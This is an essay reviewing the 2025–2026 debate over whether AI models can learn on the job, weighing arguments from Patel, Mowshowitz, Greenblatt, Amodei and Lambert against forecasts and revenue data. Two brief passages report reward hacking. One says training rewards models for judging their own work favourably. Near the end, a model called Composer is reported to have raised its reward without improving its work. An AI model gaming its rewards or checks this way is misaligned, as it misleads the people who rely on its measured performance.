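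Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that most office work depends on experience in the way Patel's does. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (June 2025), published in his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, he calls Patel an exceptional performer whose work is harder to automate than most. He thinks most white-collar hours are spent on tasks that are not bespoke and leave little worth remembering.

Mowshowitz also points out how much training people need. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Claude estimated that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, with slightly less than half of that learning on the job, and Mowshowitz accepts this as reasonable. If that rough estimate is about right, most human learning happens off the job, which is more like a developer's training run than the on-the-job learning in Patel's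 editing room. Companies spend far less on adapting a model than it costs to train a doctor, partly because the next release may make the effort worthless.

Patel's best answer is a story in Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist said her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model to solve. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because a person learns to read one laboratory's slides without anyone building a training pipeline, and next week picks up some other small skill that only that laboratory needs. He thinks every job involves a hundred such judgements a day, and that they change from day to day.

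The German supplier's use of full stops is another fact of this kind, easy to teach but useless to most other firms. Nobody has measured how many working hours depend on such facts, so both sides are generalising from jobs they know.

### Substitutes for learning on the job

Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become.

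Mowshowitz isn't sure the comparison is fair. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, look up millions more, write its own tools and retry from the same starting point. He says that with enough work and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

Mowshowitz also suggests simpler remedies for Patel's complaints. Patel found that a model helped with an essay only after he rewrote several paragraphs, and that it forgot his style by the next session. Mowshowitz would start each session with examples of past rewrites. Patel also complained that Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement after condensing its history, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a comment in the code, as programmers do for one another, though he didn't know whether this worked yet. Both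 remedies require someone to notice what is worth preserving, which a good employee does without being asked.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a broader version of this case in 2025. He thinks the problem lies in systems rather than learning, because hardly anyone has put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model can read. By an estimate he cites, everything he had published in the newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit into some existing context windows, but he had never tried giving it all to a model. He expects that giving models such context, with better retrieval and more computation, will look just like continual learning. He also rejects the aim of making AI learn as people do, and compares the industry to engineers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane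 into a 737.

Greenblatt defended custom training. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and changing a lot in response, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Models do this worse because they are poor at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for judging it favourably, and because they learn less from each example. He sees both as differences of degree that developers are reducing. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but no company offered this as an easy feature.

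Patel had already considered custom training and found it unlike how his editors learned. He wrote that a model might turn general feedback into its own practice problems, but that this sounded very hard. It would be fairly easy to test Greenblatt's suggestion directly by fine-tuning a model on clips that Patel had accepted and rejected, then having him rate its new choices alongside a person's without knowing which were which. Neither Patel nor Greenblatt reported such a test.

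In the February interview, Amodei offered programming as a counterexample. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that the model's lack of a year's experience at the company is not one of the main complaints he sees. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that if a model can read the codebase and then do what takes a new engineer six months to learn, it has learned the job in its context window.

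A model doesn't need lasting learning where the relevant knowledge is already written down, but the exchange leaves open how many jobs are like that. Amodei said that a future model doing the work of Patel's video editors would watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, study the history of edits and question the staff. The model could recover much of an editor's knowledge that way. But some of it may exist only in Patel's reactions to a draft, in which case the model would have to produce drafts and remember his reactions.

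### Patel's reply on long context

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel gives his fullest reply to people who think long context is enough. He grants that models learn well within a session and that developers may greatly extend sessions, but he objects to storing everything. He calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores about 35 million times as much per token in its context as its weights store per token of training text. Patel thinks people learn by compressing experience, and that this helps them generalise. He notes that some people with near-perfect recall of random tables struggle with metaphors and abstractions.

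He also asks where a model would get the practice. To train a model on a programming task, a developer can start a thousand agents from identical copies of the software and compare what they do. Patel calls tasks that can be practiced this way "grindable". Buying something on Amazon is easy to check but harder to grind, because the company would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. A developer can build a replica of the website for them to practice on instead. No such replica exists for winning an election or building a business, where an attempt may take years and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed. A model would have to learn these skills from very little experience.

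Patel finds it wasteful that developers use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users without improving the model. He compares a current model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

This makes shared learning both more attractive and harder to achieve. When Cursor Tab pools feedback, every user is teaching it the same thing, namely which edits people accept. Patel wants a model to learn different things from different users, and a single session rarely contains enough data for gradient updates to work well. Copies working for other customers never see one laboratory's slides, so pooling helps least with the local knowledge central to Patel's argument. A model has to learn much of that knowledge from a few examples, and copies elsewhere don't need it.

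### The December dilemma

In December 2025 Patel pointed out that developers were paying a supply chain of companies for environments in which models practise skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that building in these skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near. By AGI he meant, for example, AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He was puzzled by people who expected AGI within a few years and also welcomed the growth of this training.

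Robotics was his clearest example. With very little training, people can operate existing robots by remote control and do useful work, so he doesn't think the hardware is the main obstacle. A model that learned like a person could do the same. Without such a model, developers have to collect data from a thousand homes on how to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

One answer is Greenblatt's point that a developer has to teach a skill only once, and then every copy has it. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company. His concession about common tools leaves the first half of the dilemma weak. Accountancy firms hire people who can learn on the job, but still like them to have studied accounting. A developer that expects a breakthrough in two years also needs a product to sell in the meantime.

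Amodei gave a different answer in February. He said Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill with its environments, just as it doesn't aim to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei recalled that when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the list by doing a crude linear regression. He expects reinforcement learning to produce similar generalisation once the tasks are varied enough. On this view, practice environments are a way to produce a model that learns quickly, an option the dilemma leaves out.

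The ARC-AGI-3 results give Amodei's answer some support, since models trained this way can now work out unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people. Patel calls the wider question open. He noticed that Amodei had blamed poor performance on long contexts partly on training with shorter ones. Patel asks why practice on office tasks should carry over to building a business if practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones.

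Developers still buy training environments by the thousand. In the LessWrong post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) puts the industry that makes them at $10 billion and says it might reach $100 billion in a few years. For a typical order, an expert in cross-border company buyouts might design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. The spending is good evidence that models can't learn such work well enough on their own today, but weaker evidence about 2028, because an environment can earn back its cost long before then.

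The second half of the dilemma assumes that AI must learn like a person to reach AGI. Some people instead expect developers to build an AI that is good only at AI research, then run a million copies of it to work out how to learn from experience. In December 2025 Patel said he found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. He added that automating research does not require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so developers' spending on such skills suggested that they expected models to remain poor at learning.

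Greenblatt had already predicted the order of events that Patel found implausible, in which AI fully automates AI research before it can match the best people at learning on the job. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations. A training run of 10²⁷ operations equals about 3,300 lifetimes, and even 10²⁶, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, equals about 330. If a developer could match human learning with the same amount of computation as a human uses, the resulting AI would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concluded that human-level learning must either remain out of reach for a while or take much more computation per example. His estimate supports Patel's view that human-level learning would be very valuable, but not the view that automating AI research requires it.

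### What the record of 2026 can test

Hard intellectual work evidently doesn't always require a model that keeps learning after release. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

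But mathematics is close to ideal for a model with frozen weights. The definitions are public, a computer can check every step, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on a customer's unwritten preferences. Patel's argument is about jobs where such preferences matter, so the proof doesn't test it.

Sales are more relevant. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year. In December 2025, Patel had cited the gap between developers' revenue and knowledge workers' earnings as evidence of how much ability the models lacked. He put those earnings at tens of trillions of dollars a year and the gap at four orders of magnitude. If knowledge workers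 earn $30 trillion a year, the gap for Anthropic alone is now a factor of about 440, which is less than three orders of magnitude. Patel expected revenue from models to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Revenue is approaching that level early, without much public sign of that progress.

But revenue doesn't measure whether a model can hold a job. If much of it comes from programming, where the codebase serves as the model's memory, revenue could grow this fast even if Patel is right about other work.

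The evidence on profits fits Patel's view better. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, as one would expect if AI helped with many tasks but could rarely take over a whole job. However, the figure counts companies, so it would stay the same if the effect doubled at every company that already reported one. It also doesn't show why the other 63% reported no effect.

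Amodei's explanation is that companies need time to adopt any technology. A large company has to get AI past its lawyers and security staff, persuade managers to pay for it and plan how thousands of developers will use it. Patel calls this explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time even though it is hard to tell who will be good, and that an AI worker could read a firm's entire message history in minutes. He also cites the writer Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately.

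Amodei's best evidence is that start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large enterprises do. Both get the same product with the same ability to learn, so the delay must come from the customers. This shows that adoption takes time even when a model is ready. The evidence accounts for a delay of months at each step, but it can't show that the models are ready for the jobs Patel has in mind.

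A formula known as Amdahl's law shows why such totals can't settle the dispute. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When a third of the work goes twice as fast, the whole goes 1.2 times as fast. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up development by 15–20% overall, close to this figure. Even if AI did that third instantly, the whole would go only 1.5 times as fast. To gain more than that, a company has to increase p, the share of the work that AI speeds up. The formula gives the same result whether the remaining work is out of reach because the model doesn't know the firm, because it can't use the firm's software reliably, or because a person has to sign the accounts.

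In the interview, Patel also mentioned a study of experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. They felt more productive with AI, but he said they were about 20% less productive. That would fit his argument, since the programmers had local knowledge that the models lacked. But the study compared work with AI to work without it, so a tool that made frequent mistakes or answered slowly could have produced the same result.

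### Looking for a study that isolates learning

Some benchmarks separate learning from prior ability, as Asawa and colleagues' gain measure does. Snorkel AI quotes Asawa as saying that developers had not taught the model how to learn but "just taught it a huge amount of capabilities". The low gains at the benchmark's launch support Patel's claim that models learned little from experience, though some newer models do better.

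Measuring how little models learn does not show how much employers lose as a result. The tests by Qin and colleagues come a little closer to showing this. Experience mostly made their agents faster without improving the finished work, so a lack of memory seems mainly to slow agents down on tasks of that kind. But the tasks were short and involved no colleagues or customers whose preferences an agent could learn.

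A proper test would put copies of the same model into the same real jobs for six months. Some copies would keep everything they learned, others would lose it every night, and new employees would do the same work for comparison. If the copies that kept their experience closed most of the gap with the employees, Patel would be right about those jobs. If both sets of copies failed in the same ways, something else would be the bottleneck. No published study appears to have done this. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closest in its materials, which include realistic office files and software, but it has no comparison group of agents that lose their memories.

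### Forecasts against the record

Several participants in the debate have given dates.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Lambert | 2025 | Better handling of a user's context in 2026, and what feels like rapid adaptation in 2027 | First part broadly right, second part open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
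| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do his firm's taxes from start to finish in 2028 | Open |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job in 2032 | Open |
| Patel | December 2025 | Developers will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026 | Roughly right |
| Sholto Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved in a satisfying way in 2026 | Not met in public |
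| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two | Open |
| Amodei | February 2026 | About even odds, within one to three years, of AI that matches a video editor with six months' experience | Open |

Transformer quotes Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei had said the previous August that the problem might be easier than it seemed, which led some to wonder whether Anthropic had found something. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was doubtful. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced and add what it learned without overwriting the old.

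With less than four weeks of the year left, no public system does all of that, so on public evidence the forecast has failed. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* still called continual learning a key challenge. Douglas could point out, however, that the newest models improve at an unfamiliar board game almost as much as people do, and that "satisfying" is a vague standard. Anthropic may also have unreleased methods.

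Patel's modest forecast for 2026 was more accurate. In February, xAI advertised a model as improving every week through use, though it never explained how, and in March Cursor described its live updates. Patel had also expected competitors to copy early versions quickly. He expected the returns from deployment to diminish because the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, while the millionth might learn little that was new.

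Patel gave 2032 as the date at which he would take an even bet, so he thought earlier and later dates equally likely. His standard is strict. After six months as his video editor, for example, the AI must understand his preferences as deeply as a human editor would. A model could transform many jobs without meeting that standard. In December 2025 he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, a range that includes 2032.

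Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates both for AI doing taxes and for AI learning on the job, though he wanted to settle the details of the second bet first. He thinks an AI can split a tax return into small steps that are easy to check. He also thinks people overrate human accountants, since those at a prestigious firm once left the city tax out of his return. He quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who expected the learning limitation to last until somebody found a trick that removed it, as reinforcement learning on written reasoning had removed an earlier limitation. If Buterin is right, slow progress so far is weak evidence of when that will happen.

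### Patel's change of mind

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He changed his mind largely because of the speed of progress in mathematics. Like mathematics, AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results, and it needs less new theory. He cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI.

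Patel has not dropped the claim about jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), he said that models are less productive because they are missing learning abilities. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything.

His view of what must come first has changed. He expects AI that is good at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the models that follow to become generally capable in the way people are. He suggests that these AI researchers could improve, among other measures, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. This is very close to the plan he mocked eleven months earlier. The proofs weaken his old objection because they show that a system that doesn't learn as a child does can still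 solve problems that defeated people for generations, though they don't show that it can solve this particular problem.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, thinks the hard part is defining a measure that improves only when the model really gets better. Patel replied that good measures already exist and that methods often spread beyond their first use, like the transformer, which researchers invented for translation and now use in most language models. Wu's concern is a practical one for continual learning, because Composer found ways to raise its reward without improving its work, and automated researchers could do the same with a benchmark of learning gains.

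Lambert's view has changed less. In June 2026 he commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site that the focus on continual learning was like spending a career fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. Patel agreed that developers should keep scaling what works. He added that if models are this useful without human-like learning, models that had it would be far more powerful. In October, Lambert predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models would become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

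Others disagree mainly about speed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than even odds that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
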